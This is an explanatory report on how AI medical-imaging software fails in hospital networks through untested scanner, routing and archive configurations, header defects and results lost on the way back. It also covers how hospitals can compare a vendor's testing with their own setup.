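# AI imaging software in hospital networks: untested configurations and unexpected inputs

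## How a medical image reaches AI software, and why vendors cannot test every installation

Artificial intelligence (AI) software for medical imaging analyses scans and X-rays and gives the people who read them a probability of disease, a measurement, an outline of an organ, or a flag that moves an urgent examination up the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared more than 1,500 AI algorithms, most of them for imaging, according to Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026).

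Vendors test AI imaging software on examinations from particular scanners with particular settings. A hospital then connects the software to its own scanners, archive and network, which differ from those the vendor tested and which the hospital keeps changing. Results can therefore be wrong, missing or misleading even when the software itself has not changed since the vendor's test.

### The path of one chest CT

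Suppose a doctor orders a chest CT for a patient with a persistent cough, and the hospital runs AI software that looks for lung nodules, small round spots that may be early cancers. Even without AI, a conventional imaging workflow joins six systems, which *Creating a Medical Imaging Workflow Based on FHIR, DICOMweb, and SVG* lists as ordering, scheduling, imaging, storing, inspecting and reporting. AI adds extra steps with their own equipment. The arrangement below is typical, though hospitals vary.

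| Step | System | Who supplies it | Who configures it | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Electronic health record and radiology scheduling system | Hospital-software companies | Hospital IT and radiology staff | Patient identity, procedure name, clinical question, urgency |
| Scan | CT scanner | Scanner manufacturer | Manufacturer's engineers, physicists, radiographers | Radiation dose, area covered, timing of contrast dye |
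| Reconstruction | Scanner's computer | Scanner manufacturer | The same staff, through saved protocols | Sharpness, grain, slice thickness, number of image sets |
| Header | Scanner software, later the archive | Scanner and archive vendors | Radiographers, archive manager | Body part, series name, patient ID |
| Router | Forwarding rule in the archive, or separate software | Archive, AI or platform vendor | Archive manager or outside contractor | Which images go where, and how many copies |
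| AI server | AI software and its computer | AI vendor; often the hospital for the computer | AI vendor with hospital IT | Image size, brightness scale, score, flag |
| Result object | Output file of the AI software | AI vendor | AI vendor with the archive team | Format, level of detail, link to the patient |
| Archive and viewer | PACS | PACS vendor | PACS manager or outside contractor | Whether, where and when the result appears |
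| Reading | Radiologist with reporting software | Reporting-software vendor | Radiology department | The final report |

The scanner sends X-rays through the chest from many angles and records how much gets through. Its computer then calculates a picture from these raw data, a step called reconstruction, and it can do this in many ways. A sharp filter brings out the fine structure of the lung but also a lot of grain, while a smooth one reduces the grain but blurs small edges. One scan often yields several sets of slices, called series, with different pixel values for the same chest at the same moment.

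Each image leaves the scanner with a header, a list of labelled data fields such as patient ID, body part and scanner model. The image and header follow DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard format and protocol for storing and exchanging medical images. Some header values come from the imaging order, some from the scanner and some from what the radiographer typed. The standard also permits minor local edits later, such as replacing a patient ID with the one the receiving hospital uses.

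The examination usually goes first to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the hospital's store and viewer for medical images. A router then selects images for the AI software, mostly by their header fields. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe one such system, installed at six Canadian hospitals. It queries the PACS about every 60 seconds, picks out eligible examinations by their headers, copies them to a local server and starts the AI models specified by the hospital's rules.

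The AI server usually resizes images and rescales their brightness before analysing them. Genereaux, O'Donnell and colleagues (2021), in *AI Interoperability in Imaging*, warn that changes such as shrinking an image from 1,024 to 512 pixels a side can harm performance unless the training images were handled the same way. The general-purpose software that runs the model can also affect its results. Kadoury and colleagues saw inconsistent results because different versions of PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks, processed the images differently. They now ship each model with ten benchmark examinations so that a hospital can check whether its installation reproduces the expected predictions.

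Finally, the software saves its finding as a result object, which may be a structured list of measurements, an outline, or a copy of the image with a box on it. The result goes back to the PACS, where the radiologist should find it beside the original image.

No single party controls this whole path. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the installation of one product, which looks for spine fractures on CT, at five National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England and Wales. The arrangements for sending images to the software varied between hospitals, even apart from any differences in scanner settings. At one hospital, the local PACS lead set up the server and the forwarding rules at no extra cost. At two others, an outside company ran the radiology systems and charged £20,000 and £15,000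 for the work. At a fourth, staff could not at first create an automatic forwarding rule and sent images manually once a week. The fifth withdrew before analysing any patients.

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI studies across nine stages, from ordering to follow-up. Most of the studies covered image analysis and reporting, and far fewer covered ordering, scheduling and image acquisition.

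### Configurations and unexpected inputs

A configuration is one particular combination of scanner, scanner software, imaging settings, router, archive and AI software version. It is an evaluated configuration if the vendor or the hospital has measured the AI software's performance on it. Confirming that the software returns results does not count as measuring its performance. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, written by the developers of an AI routing platform in routine clinical use, says that they can easily add a new scanner site, but that a technically successful connection does not guarantee accurate results there.

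An unexpected input is an examination unlike those used to evaluate the software. Untested configurations routinely produce such inputs, but tested configurations can produce them too, for example when a radiographer picks the wrong protocol or a patient brings a disc of images from another hospital.

### What interoperability guarantees

Hospitals buy equipment from many manufacturers and rely on interoperability, the ability of systems to exchange data and open what they receive. DICOM makes much of this possible. A PACS from one company can store a CT from another company's scanner, keep the slices in order and attach them to the right patient.

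*DICOM PS3.1 2026c* (2026), the DICOM Standards Committee's official overview of the standard, states that DICOM does not by itself guarantee interoperability. DICOM also does not specify what a system built from several conformant devices will do as a whole, and it contains no procedure for testing whether a device conforms. Under *DICOM PS3.2 2026b* (2026), a conformant product may use whichever optional header fields, codes and services its task requires. Each manufacturer lists its choices in a published conformance statement. The committee's model wording for that document, in *DICOM PS3.2 2022a* (2022), calls comparing two such statements "just the first step" and says that the healthcare facility should establish what level of interoperability to test for.

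Data can also arrive intact and still be interpreted differently at each end. Sconfienza (2026), in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, distinguishes technical interoperability (the data move), semantic interoperability (both ends interpret them the same way) and organisational interoperability (roles and timing fit together). He considers mismatched meaning the most common hidden failure, though this is expert judgement in a position paper and not based on a count of incidents. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that series are harder to identify reliably because manufacturers fill in the series description differently and use private header fields. A rule that looks for "lung" in a series name will miss the same series under another name.

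Even if everyone agreed on what image labels mean, images with the same label could still look different. Two series can both be correctly labelled as chest CTs with one-millimetre slices but differ in grain and sharpness because two manufacturers calculated the images differently. A radiologist disregards the difference, but it may change a model's score, sometimes enough to matter.

The Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) initiative tries to narrow these gaps with profiles, which specify in detail how to use DICOM and other standards together. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) lists current profiles for AI workflow, AI results and the assessment of those results. Profiles help only where every product on the path implements them fully. Sconfienza warns that partial or inconsistent implementation leaves hospitals with pipelines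 that are "standards-compliant but functionally broken".

Mismatches can be very specific. Recall Z-0497-2025, which the FDA lists, concerns certain versions of a Philips PACS viewer that can calculate maps of blood flow. The viewer opened a blood-flow study from a Siemens CT scanner without difficulty, but it could produce incorrect maps and values when a user ran the export function on that study. A test would have missed the fault unless it combined the Philips viewer, a Siemens study and the export function.

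### Why a trained model is more exposed than ordinary software

The Philips recall shows that conventional programs can also fail without warning. But programmers usually specify what input their software accepts, and a file that doesn't meet those requirements often stops the program with an error message.

A trained model has no such built-in expectation about what an image shows. It is a long series of multiplications and additions whose coefficients the developers have fitted to example images. It can process any grid of numbers of the right size, and a last step typically converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Nothing in the calculation compares the new image with the examples. A nodule detector that receives an abdomen, or a chest in slices five times thicker than usual, will usually return a score anyway. If the score is 0.08 and the threshold (the score at or above which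 the software flags an examination) is 0.50, the radiologist sees an unflagged examination, as with a healthy chest.

Developers can add an automatic check that rejects unsuitable images before they reach the model. The check catches the differences that the developers anticipated.

### 864 configurations

The obvious remedy is to test the software on everything it will meet. Take a hospital group with 6 scanner models, 3 releases of scanner software, 4 reconstruction settings, 2 archives, 2 routers and, because its sites upgrade at different times, 3 versions of the AI software. The number of possible configurations is

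6 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 864.

Because the factors multiply, even a small purchase adds many configurations. A seventh scanner model adds 144, and a fourth AI version adds 288. If a fair measurement of each configuration took 200 examinations with a known diagnosis, the original 864 configurations would require 172,800 examinations, many from patients with the disease in question. These figures are for one customer, and the vendor's next customer has other scanners and another archive.

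However, the figure overstates the difficulty. Some combinations cannot occur, since a scanner runs only the software releases that its manufacturer made for it. More importantly, most differences are harmless. Replacing one archive with another usually leaves every pixel unchanged, and confirming this does not require 432 new accuracy studies. Testers can also cover many combinations with a few well-chosen tests, although nobody knows beforehand which differences are harmful.

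Vijjhalwar and colleagues report that two NHS hospitals successfully set up an automatic forwarding rule for CT scans. At a third, the rule sent more than 100 copies of the same scan for each eligible patient, and the workstation filled with repeat alerts. The hospital's PACS team, the outside contractor and the vendor's engineers worked on the problem for 12 weeks without finding the cause. The vendor then wrote a patch for that hospital that allowed only one scan per patient per day. The patch stopped the duplicates, but it created a configuration that existed nowhere else and would presumably also block a genuine second scan on the same day.

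### Three kinds of failure

The type of failure depends on where along the path it occurs. First, the AI software may receive the wrong examination or none at all. Second, it may receive the right examination, but with images that scanner settings or image processing have made look different from those on which the software was evaluated. Third, the software may produce a correct result that is lost or misleads someone on the way back. Each type needs a different remedy. Better routing rules will not help a model that performs poorly because of a new reconstruction filter, and neither the routing rules nor the filter affects whether the viewer can display a result.

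Kadoury and colleagues report figures from the Montreal Heart Institute, where their platform runs three models on X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Between June 6 and July 22, 2026, the models received 607 jobs and completed 515. All 92 failures occurred because the platform had retrieved a study that contained no series of the type the model needed. These failures were at least visible, because the system rejected the job and logged the reason.

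Clinicians' complaints show what that refusal did not catch. Of 140 negative ratings over 13 weeks, 41 cited a missed finding, 19 cited the wrong series or the wrong side of the body, and 14 cited delay. A missed finding may come from an altered image or from the ordinary limits of the model, and the rating alone does not show which. These numbers are not failure rates, because clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports and look more often at results that seem wrong.

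### Results that go astray on the way back

A correct AI result can arrive too late to be useful. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues, 2026) examined fracture-detection software in two Danish emergency departments. The AI result appeared in the PACS 6 to 23 minutes after the X-ray, and 8 minutes after it on average. Part of the problem was that an open image did not refresh, so a clinician already viewing the X-ray had to close and reopen it to see the software's marking. The hospital and the manufacturer attributed this to the PACS, but nobody found the cause. Among the 56 clinicians who answered a survey, delay was the most common reason for not using the tool, named by 21, while 14 named distrust of its output. Delays of this length are avoidable. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* gives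 an average turnaround of 2.8 minutes, with 94.9% of results returned in under five.

Information can also be lost because of the format of an AI result. A structured report or a digital outline keeps measurements in a form that other software can reuse, but not every PACS viewer can show one. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the fallback as a proprietary overlay or a secondary capture, which is in effect a screenshot. The radiologist can look at it, but reporting software may be unable to extract the number. Genereaux and colleagues note that formats designed for durable storage often leave the display to the viewer, so the same result object can look different at two workstations. IHE's *AI Results* profile addresses this by defining a set of result types, an encoding for each, and the minimum that a viewer must be able to display.

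*Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements* shows that the full chain can work. An AI system measured the liver and spleen on CT and recorded each value under a standardised label, and automated systems carried the values into the radiology report. For this to work, the systems at both ends had to use the same labels.

A result that appears beside the wrong patient is more dangerous. Some AI products remove names and ID numbers before sending images to a remote server, and another system must then match each result to the right patient. Viewing software can also mix up patients. In a correction listed by the FDA, GE Healthcare warned customers in May 2026 that its AW Server viewer might open the previous patient's examination without any error message. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge PACS* (2026) concerns thumbnails from one patient's study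 that may stay on screen while another patient's study is open. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Change Healthcare Radiology Solutions Software* (2025) covers reports that may not appear in full. An AI vendor that tests only its own algorithm would not detect any of these faults in viewing and reporting software.

Users can also misunderstand the software's results. Triage software for stroke flags scans that may show a blocked artery in the brain, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. In April 2022 the FDA warned that some users might not know that the software only prioritizes scans and does not diagnose, as Radiology Business reported. A missing flag is even harder to interpret, because it may mean that the software found nothing or that it never ran. If the system doesn't show which happened, a radiologist may assume that the software found nothing. Kadoury and colleagues address this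 by showing an explicit reason on the worklist whenever a model skips an examination or fails.

Each additional AI tool adds places to look for results and definitions to remember. Imaging Technology News describes a chest CT analyzed by three tools. One writes its findings into the PACS, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and the third requires a separate login. Each defines "urgent" differently. The account comes from the head of a company that sells software to combine such outputs, so he has an interest in the problem. But even a single product's results can appear in different places. The NHS spine-fracture tool sent alerts to the PACS at one hospital and used the vendor's web viewer at the others.

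Conflicting definitions of "urgent" have a cost that one can calculate. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, all of them FDA staff, note that no universal standard governs how a department should combine several triage tools. It may put every flagged examination into one fast queue, or it may rank the conditions and read the most time-critical first. Their formulas come from queueing theory. In the simplest case, with one fast queue and a radiologist who finishes the case in hand before taking an urgent one, the average waits are

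- flagged examinations: ρS / (1 − f)
- all others: ρS / [(1 − f)(1 − ρ)]

where S is the average reading time, ρ the share of the day that the radiologist is busy, and f the share that goes to flagged examinations. Take a reading time of 30 minutes and a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time. Without AI, everyone waits 120 minutes on average. If flagged examinations take up 10% of the radiologist's time, they wait 27 minutes and the rest wait 133. Now add a second tool with a looser idea of urgency, so that the flagged share rises to 30%. Flagged examinations wait 34 minutes and the others 171. The average across all patients is still 120 minutes, because a flag only moves waiting time from one patient to another.

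The patients who wait longer because of AI may also need urgent care. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a department with one tool for blocked brain arteries and another for subdural bleeding (under the membrane that lines the skull), but none for subarachnoid bleeding (around the brain). Patients with subarachnoid bleeding waited much longer than they would have without AI, under either way of ranking the flags. The simulation included only one radiologist, and the team could not obtain the hospital timestamps to confirm the result. They have released the simulator for free, so a department can enter its own caseload before it switches on a second tool.

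## Comparing what the vendor tested with what the hospital runs

A hospital can find most of its untested configurations by comparing documents, before it uses those configurations on patients. Staff list every AI tool and its version, record the scanners, software releases, protocols and routing rules that feed it, obtain the vendor's account of what it tested, and decide what to do about each difference. The hospital can do the first two steps largely alone, but the third depends on the vendor, and vendors often publish very little about the equipment they used in testing.

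### Listing the AI tools

Healthcare employers in Great Britain must keep this list by law. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since 1 October 2024, extended the required equipment inventory to software that helps staff interpret an X-ray or CT. Each entry must give the company, the brand name, the current version, the year of first installation and the year the current version went into clinical use. Inspectors can ask to see the inventory, according to the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*.

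These rules cover ionising radiation, so they do not apply to a tool that reads only MRI or ultrasound. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) that departments list those tools as well.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a voluntary US standard written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, has a longer list. It includes the rules for sending examinations to the tool and the inclusion and exclusion criteria behind them, such as accepting adults but not children.

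| Item | British regulations | ACR-SIIM list |
|---|---|---|
| Company and product name | Yes | Contacts for the supplier and the responsible clinician |
| Software version | Yes | Yes |
| When it went into use | Year only | Date |
| Intended purpose and instructions for use | No | Yes |
| Routing rules, inclusion and exclusion criteria | No | Yes |
| Results of the hospital's own acceptance tests | No | Yes |
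| Training logs and monitoring data | No | Yes |
| Scanners, scanner software and protocols that feed the tool | No | No |

The last row matters most for untested configurations. A British hospital must also list the maker, model and serial number of its X-ray machines and CT scanners in the inventory, but it doesn't have to record which scanner sends images to which AI tool. It could comply fully and still be unable to tell whether its nodule detector receives images from the old scanner at an outlying clinic. Under the American standard, physicians should understand how the imaging protocol and the scanner's manufacturer may affect a model, but the inventory has no entry for either.

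The year of installation is also not precise enough. If a tool starts flagging twice as many patients in March, staff need to know whether the version changed in February or in April.

### Recording what feeds each tool

Purchase records show which scanners a hospital owns, but not how radiographers use them or which images arrive on discs from elsewhere. Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* gives the example of a new technologist who cuts the slice thickness from 5 mm to 3 mm, after which the AI no longer performs the same way. An inventory of machines would miss this change because the scanner is the same.

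The headers of the images that reached the AI server are a better source. The PACS manager can tabulate a month of examinations by each distinct combination of values in six header fields: Manufacturer, Manufacturer's Model Name, Software Versions, Slice Thickness, Convolution Kernel (the reconstruction filter) and Patient's Age. The counts show which combinations affect hundreds of patients and which affect only two.

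Some of these fields are optional, so if one is blank, the hospital has to ask the medical physicist or the scanner's service engineer. The AI server has headers only for the examinations it received. Running the same count on the PACS, for the same month and body part, reveals examinations that should have gone to the server but did not. Someone also has to copy the routing rule into the record, with the date and the name of whoever can change it, who may work for an outside contractor.

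### Questions for suppliers

The first source on what the vendor tested is the instructions for use, the official statement of what the software is for, which inputs it accepts and how it performed in testing. Wald (2023), who chaired the American College of Radiology's informatics commission, wrote that a hospital's informatics team often receives and files this document, so it may never reach the clinicians who use the product. The college now posts these documents in its online product directory. It also asks manufacturers to disclose voluntarily which scanner makers and models they used to measure stand-alone performance, and the directory shows where a manufacturer has not answered.

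A vendor may support more equipment than it has tested, so the hospital needs both lists, in writing.

The Royal College of Radiologists offers a set of questions for suppliers. Several of them bear on this comparison:

- What validation has the supplier carried out in UK clinical settings since deployment, and on which datasets?
- Does it measure performance again after updates, or when new scanners or image-processing updates arrive?
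- Will it support local audits, including retesting after a software update?
- What figures does it give customers, such as processing time, failure rate and the share of examinations flagged?
- Does it collect adverse incidents from all its sites and report them to customers?
- How does it tell users about known limitations?

Many hospitals buy AI tools through a platform that routes images and returns results for several vendors. The college adds questions for the platform's supplier about usage logs, performance dashboards, how information passes between the platform and the model's supplier, and who produces the monitoring data when several vendors are involved. The question of who produces the data deserves an answer before the hospital signs the contract, since each company can reasonably assume that another one is doing so.

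Only one question in the whole set mentions scanners, and none asks which ones the vendor tested. The college wrote the questions to check on suppliers' surveillance of products already in use, which explains the omission, but a hospital making this comparison has to add its own:

- On which scanner makes, models and software releases did you measure performance, and with how many examinations on each, with and without the disease?
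- Which slice thicknesses, reconstruction filters and radiation doses did those examinations have?
- What were the results for each scanner separately?
- Which version of your software did you test, and is it the version we would run?
- Which inputs does the software reject, and what does the user see when it does?

The vendor should list the configurations it tested in a table, with one row for each. Suppose it instead lists two scanners, A and B, and separately lists two filters, smooth and sharp. It may have tested A only with the smooth filter and B only with the sharp one. A hospital that runs A with the sharp filter would find both items listed, although nobody has tested the software on that combination.

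### How often the evidence is missing

*Trends in clinical validation and usage* (Khunte, Chae and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest count of equipment disclosure in the United States. It covers the public FDA summaries of 151 imaging algorithms cleared up to November 2021. Eight of the summaries, or 5.3%, gave the specifications of the machines used in testing. The FDA has cleared most of the products now on sale since then, so the present share may differ.

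Later reviews of FDA documents found large gaps in more basic information, though they did not count scanners. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from all specialties, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The sample size was available for 47% of the devices and the location of the study sites for 18%. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found clinical testing in the summaries of 208 of 717 radiology devices (29%) and prospective testing in 33 (5%). They caution that the summaries may leave out tests that vendors did carry out. If a summary doesn't mention a test, a hospital therefore has to ask the vendor whether it was done.

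For *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026), Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues read the package inserts of 20 radiology AI products approved in Japan by the end of 2024. Four inserts named the makers of the imaging equipment used in stand-alone testing, and three gave results for each maker.

Those three show why the breakdown is worth asking for. One CT product found between 65% and 69% of lung nodules on scanners from each of four makers. Its false alarms varied much more, from 1.3 per patient on Canon scanners to 2.0 on GE scanners. (The review's table lists 2.9 for Siemens scanners, but its text gives 2.0 as the top of the range.) A radiologist at a hospital with GE scanners would have to dismiss about 50% more false alarms per patient than a colleague with Canon scanners.

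A second product, for chest X-rays, correctly left 97.6% of healthy cases unflagged on Fujifilm equipment and 90.9% on Philips equipment. The false-alarm rate was almost four times as high on Philips equipment, but the test included only about 250 healthy cases across three makers. If a third of them came from each maker's equipment, there were roughly eight false alarms on Philips and two on Fujifilm, a difference that could be due to chance. This is why the request is for numbers of examinations as well as percentages.

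Kelly and colleagues found in 2025 that suitability for children was unclear in 41% of radiology AI devices. The Royal College of Radiologists cites that figure in advising hospitals to get explicit written confirmation of the patients and uses for which the vendor trained and validated its model. Even when a device's label includes children, the vendor may not have validated it on them. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* reports that 149 AI devices carried such a label in 2024. Vendors had validated 28 of them on data that included children and 22 on adults alone, and there was no information for the other 99.

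Some documents omit even the type of image the software needs, so a hospital cannot use them to check whether its own images match. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined public information on 14 radiology tools certified in Europe. The material for a prostate MRI tool did not state the required magnetic field strength or scan sequences, and the material for a chest X-ray tool did not state whether it accepts frontal views, side views or both.

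Published studies fill part of the gap. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* cites an analysis of the radiology market in which only 25% of individual studies used several scanners, but most products had multi-scanner evidence once the analysts combined each product's studies. A hospital may therefore need to check all of a product's studies before concluding that nobody has tested it on a given scanner. Those studies may not identify the software version, however. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which concerns eye imaging, only 27% of 131 studies stated which version they had tested.

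An NHS trust can also use the Royal College of Radiologists' registry to find other trusts that use the same tool. One of them may already have audited it on the same type of scanner.

### Four decisions

For each difference, the hospital can accept it, restrict the software's use, test first, or exclude the images concerned. Until someone decides, the safe default is to exclude the images, because otherwise the router will keep sending them to the software.

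Hospital staff can reasonably accept a difference from the tested configuration if it cannot affect the pixels, the selection of patients or the return of results, or if someone has already measured the software's performance with that difference. The most common example is a new archive, which staff can easily check by comparing pixel values before and after storage. They should still record their reason, so that their successors know they accepted the difference deliberately.

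The hospital can restrict the software to inputs that match the vendor's test, such as scans of adults or the thin-slice series. This takes little effort and preserves most of the benefit, but it works only if the router can identify those inputs by something more reliable than a series name.

Testing first is appropriate when a difference from the vendor's tested setup may well alter the images and the scanner is busy enough to supply a sample in reasonable time. The hospital runs an acceptance test before clinicians can see the software's results. This is the most expensive option, and it makes little sense for a tool that few people want.

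Excluding an input is right when the instructions for use rule it out, when the hospital could never gather enough cases to test it, or when a wrong result could do serious harm and nobody would catch the error later. For tools not explicitly validated in children, the Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to avoid use or to apply rigorous local oversight and audit. Excluded patients lose whatever benefit the tool offers, and staff have to know which patients are excluded.

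### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital wants to run version 4.1 of a lung-nodule detector on three CT scanners. The vendor states in writing that it tested version 4.1 on adults, with 1 mm slices and a smooth filter, on maker A's model A10 with software release 6 and on maker B's model B20 with release 3. It also says that the product supports all CT scanners. The hospital scans only adults and always uses the smooth filter.

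| Scanner | Chest CTs a month | Difference from the vendor's test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A10, release 6 | 400 | Images pass through a different archive | Accept |
| 1: A10, release 6 | The same 400 | Scanner sends a 5 mm series as well as the 1 mm series | Restrict to the 1 mm series |
| 2: B20, release 4 | 250 | Newer release with a new noise-reduction method | Test first |
| 3: C5, release 2 | 15 | Vendor never tested this maker | Exclude |

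The physicist has checked that the archive leaves pixel values unchanged. The router can identify and hold back the 5 mm series by its slice thickness, which the scanner writes into the header. On scanner 2, the maker's new release changes how the computer calculates the image, so the vendor's figures for release 3 may not apply. Scanner 2 produces 200 examinations in less than a month, though collecting enough confirmed nodules will take longer. Scanner 3 would need more than 13 months to produce 200 examinations.

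On the first day, the detector covers 400 of the hospital's 665 monthly chest CTs, or 60%. If scanner 2 passes its test, coverage rises to 98%. The remaining 2% come from scanner 3, which is excluded. Each row also needs an owner, a date and the event that would reopen the decision. For scanner 1, that event is the arrival of release 7.

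## Sending the right images to the software and refusing the wrong ones

A hospital that decides to restrict or exclude an input has to turn that decision into a routing rule. Most rules compare a few header fields with fixed values. Staff rename those fields or leave them blank for reasons unrelated to AI, so a rule that worked at installation can later send the software no images, too many images or the wrong series.

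### A published routing rule

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) connected three of its own AI models to its scanners. Hawkins, Olson and colleagues (2023) published the rules in *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment*.

| Model | Image type | Study description | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours | MRI | BRAIN*NAV | On a list of pilot scanners |
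| Outlines the liver before a transplant | CT | ABDOMEN FOR LIVER DONOR WITH CONTRAST | On a list of pilot scanners |
| Detects hip fractures | Digital X-ray | PELVIS | On a list of pilot scanners |

Every new image passes through the router. The router sends an image to the hip model only if the image type is the code for a digital X-ray, the study description (a text label for the whole examination) matches PELVIS, and the station name is that of a listed machine.

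These rules select examinations, but a model usually needs one particular series. The brain MRI takes about 40 minutes and produces about a gigabyte of images, which all went to the AI server. Software there searched the image headers for a text pattern to find the right series. UCSF's engineers had to modify the standard tools for this, partly so that one series with unexpected header values would not stop the conversion of the others.

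Some AI platforms instead wait for the hospital's message that an examination is finished. *Bringing AI to the clinic* points out that these messages contain no details of how the scanner took the images, so the platform often has to query the PACS to find out whether the images are suitable.

### How ordinary changes break a rule

Suppose a hospital copies the hip rule, and its two listed X-ray machines produce 100 pelvic examinations a week.

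1. The department renames the examination from PELVIS to XR PELVIS AP. The text no longer matches exactly, so the model receives nothing. The router logs no error, because no transfer failed.
2. A technician repairs the rule by accepting any description that contains PELVIS. The 100 examinations return, but XR PELVIS CHILD and XR PELVIS LATERAL now come with them.
3. The hospital buys a third machine. Its name is not on the list, so its patients get no AI result, while the weekly count stays at 100 and looks normal. Deleting the list would solve this, but then every future machine would feed the model without a test.
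4. A radiographer leaves the study description blank. The examination fails the match and never reaches the model.
5. The technician adds a line that blocks patients under 18. If the age field is blank, the line typically does not apply, and the child's X-ray goes through.

The last two cases show that a blank field can exclude a suitable patient or admit an unsuitable one, depending on how the rule is written. For safety-critical limits such as age, a rule should require a valid value and hold back any examination without one.

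The software can also pick the wrong series. *Reengineering Workflow for Curation of DICOM Datasets* (Bennett, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes MRI series in which each of several hundred images had its own series description. Many PACS store only the description of the first image to arrive, so whether a rule that matches text in the description selects such a series can depend on which image arrived first.

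*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports several failures of this kind at Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 AI algorithms of its own. In one case, someone changed a series description on the MRI scanners, and the weekly runs of a tool that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero. Staff had to start the tool on request until the team rewrote the rule.

New CT scanners caused the opposite problem. Mayo had developed a tool that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain on images from conventional scanners. Its routing rule also accepted images from new photon-counting scanners, which often produce larger images and thinner slices. The software often ran for over an hour on these images and then stopped without a result. Specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 to 44 minutes.

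Each failure looked unique when staff reported it, and the team found the pattern only when it compared a year of failures with successes. Some series from the new scanners had worked, so blocking the scanners would have excluded usable images. The team instead excluded images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model.

Hospitals can reduce such failures by controlling how procedures and protocols are named. Sconfienza recommends standard terms for key fields, a catalogue that maps local procedure names to them, and periodic audits of the most common procedures. Mayo's experience also suggests that the radiographers and physicists who can rename a protocol need to know which AI tools depend on its name.

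### Defects in headers and files

Even a correct rule can deliver a defective examination. The most common defects have different effects on a model.

| Defect | Typical cause | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong body part | Radiographer used a preset protocol for another region | Returns a score for anatomy it cannot assess |
| Wrong orientation | Systems store rows or slices in a different order | Misses the target or reports the wrong side |
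| Missing slices | Software starts before the transfer is complete | Misses a lesion in the gap or measures it as too small |
| Several reconstructions | Scanner sends both sharp and smooth series | Uses the wrong series or gives two different answers |
| Inverted grey scale | Software ignores the header field that defines black and white | Analyses a photographic negative |
| Lost scaling values | Conversion or export drops two header fields | Reads every density wrongly |

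Radiologists may not notice these differences, because a PACS viewer corrects for many of them and a person mentally corrects for others. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* notes that wrong or blank header fields usually do not interfere with viewing. Bennett and colleagues repaired a collection of scans from more than 1,000 patients in which faulty de-identification had given individual slices their own spatial reference. Early users had no trouble because they read only the pixels, but others later found that workstations that build a three-dimensional volume from the headers could not use the scans.

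Lost scaling values are easy to follow in numbers. A CT file stores whole numbers, and the header gives a slope and an intercept that convert them to Hounsfield units (HU), the standard scale of density on which water is 0:

density = stored value × slope + intercept.

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024, a stored value of 1,104 in the spongy bone of a vertebra means 80 HU, which suggests weak bone. If the intercept is missing and the software assumes zero, it measures the same bone at 1,104 HU, as dense as the hard outer shell of a healthy bone, and would find strong bones in every patient.

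A scan's orientation can prevent a tool from producing a result. *VLM-Assisted Routing and HU-Traceable DICOM Adaptation for Lumbar CT HU Measurement* (Ye, Peng and Kamishima, 2026) tested software that measures bone density in the lower spine on 80 public abdominal CTs. The software produced no measurements when run directly on the scans, 53 when the team first cropped each scan around the spine, and 75 when they also corrected the orientation. These counts don't show whether the measurements were good, which the study also examined.

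### How often headers are wrong

Nobody has measured a general error rate for headers, and the available figures come from particular archives and fields. *Building RadiologyNET* reports that the body-part field was empty in 59.4% of cases in a hospital archive, so the developers had to infer the body part from other fields. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that only 56.5% of 22,274 series descriptions named the direction of the X-ray view, and that 2.9% of those would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. A rule that relied on series descriptions would have missed almost half of the images and misdirected some of the rest.

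One cause of wrong body-part labels is that radiographers often select a preset protocol. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* explains that the preset implies a body part. A radiographer may reasonably use a protocol for another region if it suits the patient's build better, and the images are then good but mislabelled.

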